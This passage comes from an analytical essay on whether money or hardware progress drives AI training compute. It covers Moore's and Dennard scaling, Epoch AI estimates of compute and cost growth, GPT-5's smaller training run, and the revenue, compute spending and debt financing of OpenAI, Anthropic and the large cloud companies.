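These irregularities are evidence against a constant rate of progress, but they give the feedback account little support unless the changes in pace followed changes in money. In his 1995 review, Moore found that the contribution from finer lines had stayed almost exactly on one exponential for 35 years. The transistor counts for Intel's processors also depended on design decisions, such as whether to put fast memory on the same chip, so they are a poor measure of what manufacturing could achieve.

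Tuomi's argument about demand is a stronger challenge. Chipmakers regularly developed more capacity than anyone had asked for and relied on others to find uses for it. In the early 1960s, Fairchild, Moore's employer before Intel, promised chips at prices well below the cost of making them because it expected that cost to fall. This suggests that supply came before demand, but Fairchild could afford to sell at a loss only because it expected large sales later, so expected demand still influenced the investment.

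Intel's exit from the DRAM business shows what can happen when demand falls short of expectations. In 1983, customers told Intel they would need about three times as many chips as it thought it could make. The industry built factories to meet the forecasts, but actual demand was only about a third of what was forecast. Prices collapsed, and Intel cut a third of its workforce. It had just developed a leading one-megabit DRAM, but producing it would have required about $400 million of new facilities. With no prospect of profit, Intel stopped making DRAM.

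Intel's withdrawal from DRAM is good evidence that lack of revenue can stop a company even when its technology works. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because competitors, especially in Japan, continued to make DRAM. A graph of the best available chip over time wouldn't show the withdrawal, so smooth progress across an industry doesn't mean that money was unimportant to the firms in it.

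### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In the mid-2000s, physical limits interrupted one of computing's longest trends even though demand was strong. For decades, each new generation of transistors had been both smaller and faster. Moore had noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for this kind of shrinking, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

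The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor must move per volt, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by 30%. Capacitance also falls by 30%, and the clock can run about 43% faster. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half its previous level. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so that area uses about the same power as before and the chip gets no hotter.

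The scheme depends on lowering the voltage, but engineers eventually could not lower it much further because transistors that work at very low voltages leak too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays the same while the dimensions shrink and the clock speeds up as before, power per unit of area doubles with each generation. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by about 43%. Chips soon became too hard to cool, and the clock speeds of ordinary processors levelled off at a few billion cycles a second.

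The trend in clock speed ended even though buyers still wanted faster processors and chipmakers still had large research budgets. This contradicts the simplest version of the feedback account, in which enough money always buys the next improvement. A forecast that extended the trend would also have been wrong. Transistors continued to shrink, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processor cores on a chip. This helped programs that could divide their work between cores but did little for programs whose steps had to run in order. The money therefore still bought progress, but that progress was worth much less to some users than to others.

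### Specialised chips and the cost of a transistor

The end of rising clock speeds also changed who paid for general-purpose processors. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that these processors had improved through their own feedback loop, in which better processors attracted more users, whose purchases paid for further improvements. When improvement slowed, some users gained more by switching to specialised chips, which left fewer buyers to finance the next general-purpose design.

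For example, suppose a new generation of general-purpose processors doubles performance and costs $5 billion to develop, and manufacturers spend a tenth of their $25 billion in yearly sales on developing it. A generation then takes two years, and a specialised chip that starts out ten times as fast keeps its lead for about 6.6 years. If buyers responsible for 30% of sales leave, a generation takes almost 2.9 years, and the specialised chip keeps its lead for about 9.5 years. The longer lead makes switching worthwhile for more users, which further reduces the money available to develop general-purpose processors.

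The argument shows how a feedback loop can weaken while total spending on computing rises. But physical limits started the slowdown, so it's hard to tell how much of the later decline was due to lost sales. Processors and AI chips also share manufacturing technology, so a buyer who moves from processors to AI chips stops paying for processor design but may still pay for finer lithography, often in the same factories.

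Both kinds of chip also depend on whether transistors continue to get cheaper, and the industry disagrees about whether Moore's law still holds. *doc.surf's Moore's law* records that in September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered it dead, while Intel's Pat Gelsinger disagreed. The answer depends partly on the measure, because the number of transistors on a chip can rise even if each one costs as much as before.

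If yields stay the same, the cost per working transistor is proportional to the wafer price divided by the density. If a new process raises density by 50% and the wafer price by 25%, the cost per transistor falls by 17%. If density rises by only 15% for the same increase in price, the cost rises by 9%. A 15% gain in density would meet Moore's condition of a 30% fall in cost per doubling only if the wafer price rose by no more than 7%. Companies that make chips for others don't publish what each customer pays, so figures for 2025 and 2026 depend on outside estimates of wafer prices, and a small error in such an estimate can make a falling cost appear to rise.

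If the cost per transistor stopped falling, AI would lose one source of cheaper computation but not the gains from specialised units and lower precision. Those gains can't continue indefinitely either, just as Moore expected in 1975 that the gains from cleverness would run out.

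## What the growth of AI training compute is made of

On a log scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in AI training compute, and larger budgets account for most of the rest. This split comes from growth rates that researchers estimated separately. Multiplied together, those rates should equal the overall growth rate, which is uncertain. Published estimates of overall growth since 2010 range from about 2× to more than 11× a year, depending on the sample.

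### Why the measured rates differ

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. It rose 300,000-fold from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. The sample had only 15 systems. According to the selection rule quoted by AI Impacts, each had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time and come with enough information to estimate its compute. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* objected that such data describe only the best-resourced projects.

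With so few systems, the growth estimate depends heavily on the last one, AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet used roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a 300,000-fold rise puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³. Most of that compute went to simulating games to generate training data. Epoch AI's cost table lists only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, presumably because it leaves out the simulated games.

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI published a larger analysis, which went back to the 1950s and divided the record into three eras. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months. After that, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) spread, it doubled about every six months. From late 2015, large companies also built a separate group of much bigger models, whose compute doubled about every ten months. Epoch's 2024 update had three times as many estimates and replaced the separate group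 with a simpler definition of the frontier, the ten models that used the most compute at any given time.

| Sample | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selected large systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× |
| Notable models | before 2010 | 1.5× |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Separate group of very large models | late 2015–early 2022 | 2.3× |
| Ten largest models at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× |
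| Ten largest models at release | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× |

A model counts as notable if its paper has over 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started small and caught up with the largest models around 2020. If a field starts with a tenth of the frontier's compute and catches up in three years while the frontier grows 5× a year, the field's compute grows almost 11× a year. Growth this fast can't continue once the field reaches the frontier.

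The estimate for the ten largest models since 2018 leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related system. Including them lowers it from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, because they raise the starting point. Epoch AI puts overall growth at 4–5× a year, a reasonable summary of samples that differ mainly in which models they include.

### The gap in the record after early 2025

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The evidence is much thinner for the last part of that period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data from after early 2025 on closed models, which their developers don't release for others to inspect.

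The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown 5× a year since then, it would have reached nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. The list has no run that large, which could mean that growth slowed or only that developers kept their figures secret. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4, the record grew by about 3.9× a year, but two models are too few to show a slowdown.

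### More chips, longer runs and faster hardware

Epoch AI broke down the growth since 2018 for the ten largest models at any time.

| Factor | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 1.14 a year. Epoch attributes the difference to incomplete records, since developers may disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.27× a year, close to the direct measurement. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, has also risen by about 1.1× a year, which would bring the product in the table to 4.0×. The utilisation estimate is weak because only 22 models have figures for it.

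Using more chips contributed most to the growth in training compute, about 40% on a log scale, and longer training runs contributed a third. Run length grew 1.53× a year, which would turn a one-week run in 2018 into a three-month run by 2024. Epoch AI finds slower growth in run length, 1.4× a year, for frontier language models since 2020. Run length can't keep growing for long, because runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic.

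The table doesn't list number format as a separate factor. Training compute counts operations, whether they use 16 bits or 8, so a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 can roughly double its measured training compute with the same chips in the same time. Any such gain must be included in either speed per chip or the unexplained gap. Halving the bits once over six years would add 12% a year. If all of that gain were in speed per chip, speed per chip would have grown 1.26× a year without it, instead of 1.41×.

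### What the runs cost

The number of chips and the length of a run both cost money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated what developers paid for 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, up to the end of 2023. A run doesn't use up its chips, so the study charges it only for the value they lose in the meantime:

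hardware cost of a run ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

The factor 0.32 comes from the rate at which newer chips make old ones less valuable. If a developer uses 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each for a 90-day training run, the chips cost $300 million to buy, but the run costs only about $24 million plus electricity. For GPT-4, the study estimates that the hardware cost $800 million and the run cost $40 million.

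On this measure, costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016. Cottier and colleagues first gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and their revised version gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud rental prices imply costs about twice as high but almost the same growth, 2.5× a year. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, which have no market price, changes the result more, raising growth to about 3.0× a year.

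The study also projected that a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. On that path, the most expensive run of July 2025 would have cost about $300 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million, so spending was somewhat ahead of the projection.

The physical and financial estimates agree fairly well. If the number of chips grows 1.69× a year and the length of runs 1.53×, the chip-hours in a run grow 2.6× a year, only slightly faster than cost. An hour on a frontier chip therefore cost about the same from year to year, and hardware progress mostly made that hour more productive through faster chips.

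### How much more a dollar buys each year

Epoch AI's analysis of frontier labs found that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while its study of chip purchases from 2023 to 2025 found a rate of 49%, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The second figure is based on a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to fewer bits doesn't count as progress. Any gain from such a switch in training comes on top of the 49%.

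The improvement was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast made in mid-2024 by extending the previous 18 months' trend would have missed almost all of the improvement that followed. The longer-term average is similar to the newer figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so price-performance also rose about 49% a year over that period.

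These figures also depend on the market for chips. Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners and avoids Nvidia's high margin. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise computation per dollar even if neither company improved its technology. Strong demand can lower it. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so anyone renting at the new prices got 23% less computation per dollar. An exogenous trend in price-performance wouldn't respond to demand in this way. But the rise in prices doesn't support the loop in Wright's law either, since in that loop more demand makes the product cheaper. That effect could still appear when new production arrives.

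### Multiplying money by price-performance

Epoch also gives two figures for the yearly growth of training costs, 2.4× on its cost page (the same as Cottier and colleagues) and 3.5× on its dashboard. They probably differ because they cover different models and years. The table multiplies each by both estimates of price-performance. The last two columns show the yearly growth left to explain, first for the ten largest models since 2018 (4.2×) and then for frontier language models since 2020 (5×). A number below 1 means the product exceeds the observed growth.

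| Cost growth | Price-performance growth | Product | Left over from 4.2× | Left over from 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 1.30× | 3.1× | 1.35× | 1.60× |
| 2.4× | 1.49× | 3.6× | 1.17× | 1.40× |
| 3.5× | 1.30× | 4.6× | 0.92× | 1.10× |
| 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× | 0.81× | 0.96× |

The first row combines the most widely cited figures and leaves unexplained growth of 1.60× a year, which would compound to more than tenfold in five years. These two factors make up total training compute by definition, so the gap must come from the estimates rather than a third source. The estimates cover different models and periods, and mostly leave out gains from number formats and utilisation.

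Comparing individual models avoids some of these problems, because the cost and compute figures refer to the same training runs. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 cost about $2 million in 2020 and Grok 4 about $500 million in 2025, a rise of 2.9× a year. Compute rose 4.2× a year, so each dollar bought 1.44 times as much computation as the year before. This is only one pair of models, and GPT-3's cost is rounded, but the result lies well inside the range of the table.

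Spending accounts for 69% to 83% of the growth that the two factors explain, depending on which row is right. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

### Growth on a constant budget

If developers stopped raising their budgets for individual runs, training compute would grow only as fast as computation per dollar.

| | Price-performance up 30% a year | Price-performance up 49% a year | Training compute up 5× a year |
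|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 5.2 months |
| Time to grow tenfold | 8.8 years | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Growth over five years | 3.7× | 7.3× | 3,125× |

A developer that spent $500 million on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 could buy between 2 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the same amount in 2030. Halving the number of bits used to represent each number in the calculation would double this once. Training for longer wouldn't help, because at a fixed budget a run that lasts twice as long can use only half as many chips.

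### Steady growth through a change of funders

The strongest argument for a fixed trend is that training compute kept growing at about the same rate while the kinds of organizations paying for it changed. In 2016, one of the ten largest models was PolyNet, an image classifier from the Chinese University of Hong Kong that cost about $600 to train. Within a few years, nearly all the largest runs came from companies such as Google and OpenAI, and by 2025 xAI was spending hundreds of millions of dollars of its investors' money on a single run. A university, Google and a venture-funded start-up have different reasons to train a model, yet Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024 and 4.4× a year from February 2022 onwards.

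A sudden inflow of money also had no obvious effect on the growth rate. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity were then growing about 6× a year, compared with 2.5× since 2024. The training compute of the largest models had no comparable jump. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 would have put the largest run at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

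The evidence that growth has been constant is weaker than it first appears. The 90% interval for growth since February 2022 runs from 1.5× to 11.8×, which is compatible with either a large slowdown or a large acceleration. Forecasters in 2020 also didn't have the 4× figure. Data up to June 2020 gave 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest, and extrapolating those rates to December 2023 would have produced predictions that differed by a factor of 15.

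Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.5× a year, roughly what cheaper hardware alone would provide, so the typical budget for a run can hardly have grown. Around 2010 to 2012, growth rose to about 4× a year because researchers found that neural networks trained on graphics processors gave much better results, which made larger runs worth paying for. Hardware didn't suddenly start improving much faster in those years.

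The second change came around 2018, when growth in the training compute of the ten largest models slowed. A curve with a break fitted better than a single exponential in all 1,000 random resamples of Epoch AI's data. However, the date of the break and the growth rate after it depend on how outliers are treated. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers already had, so they could grow very quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

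A trend that depends on time alone doesn't explain why growth accelerated around 2012, or why the rate shouldn't change again. A defender of the fixed trend could still say that a new trend began then and has held since, apart from a modest slowdown. The acceleration is weaker evidence for economic feedback than against a fixed trend, because neural networks earned very little in 2012. It shows that growth depends on what developers expect to gain from a larger training run. A company or government might value that gain for reasons other than revenue.

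The change of funders also has a simple economic explanation. Early runs cost so little that a large company could multiply their budgets many times with little effect on its finances. Steady growth under those conditions is weak evidence of how compute will grow once a single run is a major expense.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025.

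Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it for particular tasks, which until 2024 usually took about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could spend $22 million in total and match a model that had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

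OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments. Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and waiting would have cost OpenAI revenue.

The smaller training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 is good evidence against a fixed trend for an individual developer. It's weaker evidence about the industry, since Grok 4 set a new record for training compute only a month before GPT-5 came out. The smaller run also contradicts the simplest feedback account, in which more money means a larger training run, because Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI seems to have used its compute where it expected the largest improvement, which for a time was in experiments and post-training.

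Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55× a year, not much more than developers would have got from better hardware on a constant budget. The 5× trend describes the models with the most compute, which weren't always the most capable.

Epoch expected the pattern to end because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 is still the largest run on Epoch's list, so the public record doesn't show whether this happened.

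### OpenAI's capacity as a check

OpenAI's data centres provide a check that doesn't depend on estimates for individual models. Its chief financial officer reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch reads these as year-end figures. Friar presented the growth in capacity as part of a loop with revenue, which grew at nearly the same rate.

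Electrical power grew about 3.1× a year, but newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts gigawatts into H100-equivalents (one equals the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) by assuming OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
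| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million |

Capacity therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1× a year. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gives almost the same total for 2025 but a higher one for 2024, about 506,000. Growth in 2025 would then be 3.2× instead of 4.5×.

A growth rate near 4× fits the trend in training compute, but capacity and training compute are different measures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs that count as training compute.

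The final training run probably makes up a smaller share of the compute used to develop a model than it once did. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, based mostly on evidence from models from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which is 10 to 25 times the cost of a single run at $200 million to $500 million. The comparison is rough because a year's research covers several models.

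OpenAI's fleet had also become very large compared with any known training run. If its chips at the end of 2025 had achieved 40% of their peak speed, they could have performed the operations used to train Grok 4 in about eight days. A developer with this much capacity can keep increasing its final runs for a while even if its capacity stops growing. Using the whole fleet for a hundred days instead of eight would raise training compute about 12-fold, enough for a year and a half of growth at 5× a year, though it would leave no chips for users during the run. Final runs can also shrink while capacity grows, as happened at OpenAI with GPT-5. For a few years, then, the size of final runs is a poor measure of whether money is driving compute. Total capacity is a better measure, though it includes the chips that serve customers.

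### Early predictions that cost would end the trend

Two months after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments would soon become unaffordable if they kept growing that fast. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also called the trend unsustainable, citing its cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of engineering such large systems.

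They were right about that rate. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 50,000 times as much as Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that run would have cost about $25 trillion, close to the yearly output of the US economy.

Growth slowed around 2018 and settled at 4–5× a year, but cost probably didn't cause the slowdown. The most expensive run in Epoch's table at the time had cost about $600,000, and a single run in 2025 cost more than 800 times as much, so the largest companies could certainly have afforded bigger runs in 2018. They may have seen too little reason to pay for them, or lacked the clusters and methods to use enough chips at once.

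## Who pays for AI compute, and whether revenue sustains it

Epoch AI estimates that compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. The money for AI compute comes from customers who pay for AI products, large technology companies that spend profits from their other businesses, and investors and lenders who expect AI to earn more later.

Only revenue from AI products completes the economic feedback loop. If Google pays for chips with income from search advertising, its AI spending can grow for years whether or not AI earns anything. That spending acts much like outside growth in the loop equations. Capital raised on expected revenue keeps the loop going only while investors believe the revenue will come.

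### Revenue against the compute bill

Most published revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate at the end of a year is far above its revenue for that year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was about $4.5 billion.

| Company and year | Revenue | Compute spending |
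|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | about $2bn run rate at year-end | no figure |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5.5bn run rate at year-end | about $5bn on research alone (estimate) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $21bn run rate at year-end | about $17bn (estimate) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | over $40bn run rate in August | about $50bn (company commitment) |
| Anthropic, 2023 | far below OpenAI's | $433m (compiled by Epoch AI) |
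| Anthropic, 2024 | $1bn run rate at year-end | about $1.7bn (interpolated) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn over the year (press report) | $6.8bn (estimate from a press report) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $65bn run rate at the end of July (press report) | close to $40bn a year in the third quarter (compiled by Epoch AI) |

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) is the source of the run rates, which are based on company statements and press reports. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending in November 2026 was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

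In 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, this had fallen to about 60 cents, assuming that revenue stayed at July's rate. The ratio was similar in the second quarter if the compute bill was growing fourfold a year, which would have made it about $7 billion. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports revenue of more than $11.5 billion for that quarter. So by mid-2026, Anthropic's customers were paying more than its whole compute bill, including training.

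OpenAI hadn't reached that point. Its run rates imply revenue of about $12 billion over 2025, which means it spent $1.40 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Its planned compute spending for 2026 exceeds its August 2026 run rate. Park, a weak source that cites documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had only $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about half its average quarterly compute budget. This is hard to reconcile with a run rate above $40 billion in August unless revenue grew very fast over the summer.

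Investors therefore still covered a large part of the two companies' costs. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* put their combined cash burn at more than $30 billion a year, mostly for training, when their combined revenue was about $70 billion.

The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full $100, while OpenAI would book only the part that the platform passes on. If platforms kept 20% of everything Anthropic sells, its compute bill would be about 75 cents per dollar of revenue it kept, so its revenue would still cover the bill.

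A company can run large deficits even if all its compute pays for itself. Suppose every dollar of compute brings in $1.50 a year later. If the company quadruples its compute spending every year, this year's revenue covers only 1.5/4, or 37.5%, of this year's bill, and investors have to provide the rest. If it increased spending by only 50% a year, revenue would cover the whole bill. Losses are therefore poor evidence that a boom is speculative. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much more informative, because its revenue exceeded its compute bill while that bill was growing fourfold.

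Smaller developers depend far more on investors. The Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary of those accounts, Minimax spent about $3.40 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about $7 in the first half of the year.

It is uncertain how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue can keep growing this fast. Their combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye think the latest acceleration might be temporary, because it came after coding agents (programs that do programming tasks with little supervision) became good enough for wide use in late 2025. ChatGPT caused a similar jump, after which OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold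 a year. Growth may already be slowing again. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again, though the dates and amounts are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence.

### Anthropic's $50 billion of debt

Most of the cost of a data centre comes before it earns any revenue. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. A developer that wants to grow several-fold a year can't wait for revenue to accumulate, so it has to borrow against future revenue.

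Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and the other $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

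Anthropic borrowed none of this directly. A company created to finance the chips borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. The lenders are funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips and profits from their sale, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, though its losses are reportedly capped at $29 billion.

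The data centres are financed in a similar way. Project companies borrow to build them and rent the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the developer gave Google rights to acquire its shares in return for this support.

The lenders hold three classes of the chip debt:

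| Amount | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | yes | before the unguaranteed debt | 1 point above US Treasury yields |
| $24bn | yes | before the unguaranteed debt | 5.75% |
| $4.5bn | no | last | 8.5% |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the last two rates shows roughly how much lenders worried about Anthropic. If the gap only covered expected losses, and lenders expected to lose everything in a default, it would imply a 2.75% chance of default each year, or 13% over five years. If they expected to recover half, the five-year chance would be about 25%. The true figure is probably lower, because lenders also charge for bearing risk and because the unguaranteed debt would be repaid last. These are the terms of a risky but ordinary loan. Lenders who thought AI revenue was about to collapse would have charged much more or refused to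 lend.

The commitment looked much riskier when Anthropic announced the programme than it did by the end of July 2026. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest takes roughly $8.2 billion a year, which was over 90% of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the announcement and about an eighth of the run rate at the end of July. Lenders arranged much of the money before revenue jumped, so in early 2026 the feedback loop depended on the revenue they expected. Within months, revenue had largely met those expectations.

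Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence supports this for the near term, but Broadcom had to guarantee 87% of the chip debt. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price and guaranteed share, this would take nearly $700 billion of debt, of which Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion. A fall in demand for AI would make lenders more likely to need the guarantee, but it would also reduce Broadcom's sales and so weaken its ability to pay.

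The collateral loses value quickly too. If computation per dollar improves by 49% a year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, chips that cost $34.5 billion could be replaced for about $15.5 billion after two years. With equal yearly payments, the borrower would still owe about $22 billion at that point. Old equipment would hold more of its value during a chip shortage, but a leading developer would be more likely to default during a glut.

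### Capital spending overtakes cash flow

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build much of the world's AI capacity, some for their own use and some to rent out. Until recently, they paid for it mostly from the cash their existing businesses generated. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled the five companies' combined capital expenditure (capex) from company filings. It rose from $150 billion in 2023 to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion. The paper's estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion, although none of the companies has given formal guidance for that year.

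Epoch AI compared these companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On these trends, the companies' combined capex would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the date shifts by about a quarter either way depending on where the fit starts. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow by June 2026, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028.

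Amazon's capital spending used nearly all of its operating cash flow in the year to March 2026. Operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

If both trends continued past the crossover, outside money would have to pay for 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two. The companies have started to raise this money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds, and FactSet (2026) describes large leasing arrangements.

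All five companies remain profitable, but profit is slow to reflect spending on equipment because accountants spread the cost over the equipment's life. If equipment lasts four years and purchases grow 70% a year, the yearly charge against profit is only about half of what the company spends that year. Most of the cost of each year's purchases reduces profit in later years, even if the company stops buying.

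Part of the large companies' cash flow is rent that AI developers pay for computing, some of it with investors' money. Other businesses' profits and AI revenue are therefore not fully separate sources of funding either. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 figure for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of its Trainium chips. If the two developers couldn't raise money, Amazon would lose part of its reason for building the capacity, even if its online shop were doing as well as before.

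The Next Web reports that analysts' forecasts of 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, while the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled. Economic feedback would produce this pattern, though some of the extra money may have paid for higher prices. According to Epoch AI, memory grew from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

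### Do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

The loop continues only if lower costs bring in more money in total. In early 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that more efficient algorithms would instead raise spending, for two reasons.

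The first is a performance effect, in which a better algorithm makes large training runs more attractive because they produce better models. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of improvement. DeepSeek's innovations should also work at the largest scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, mostly helps other developers catch up and gives the leader little reason to spend more.

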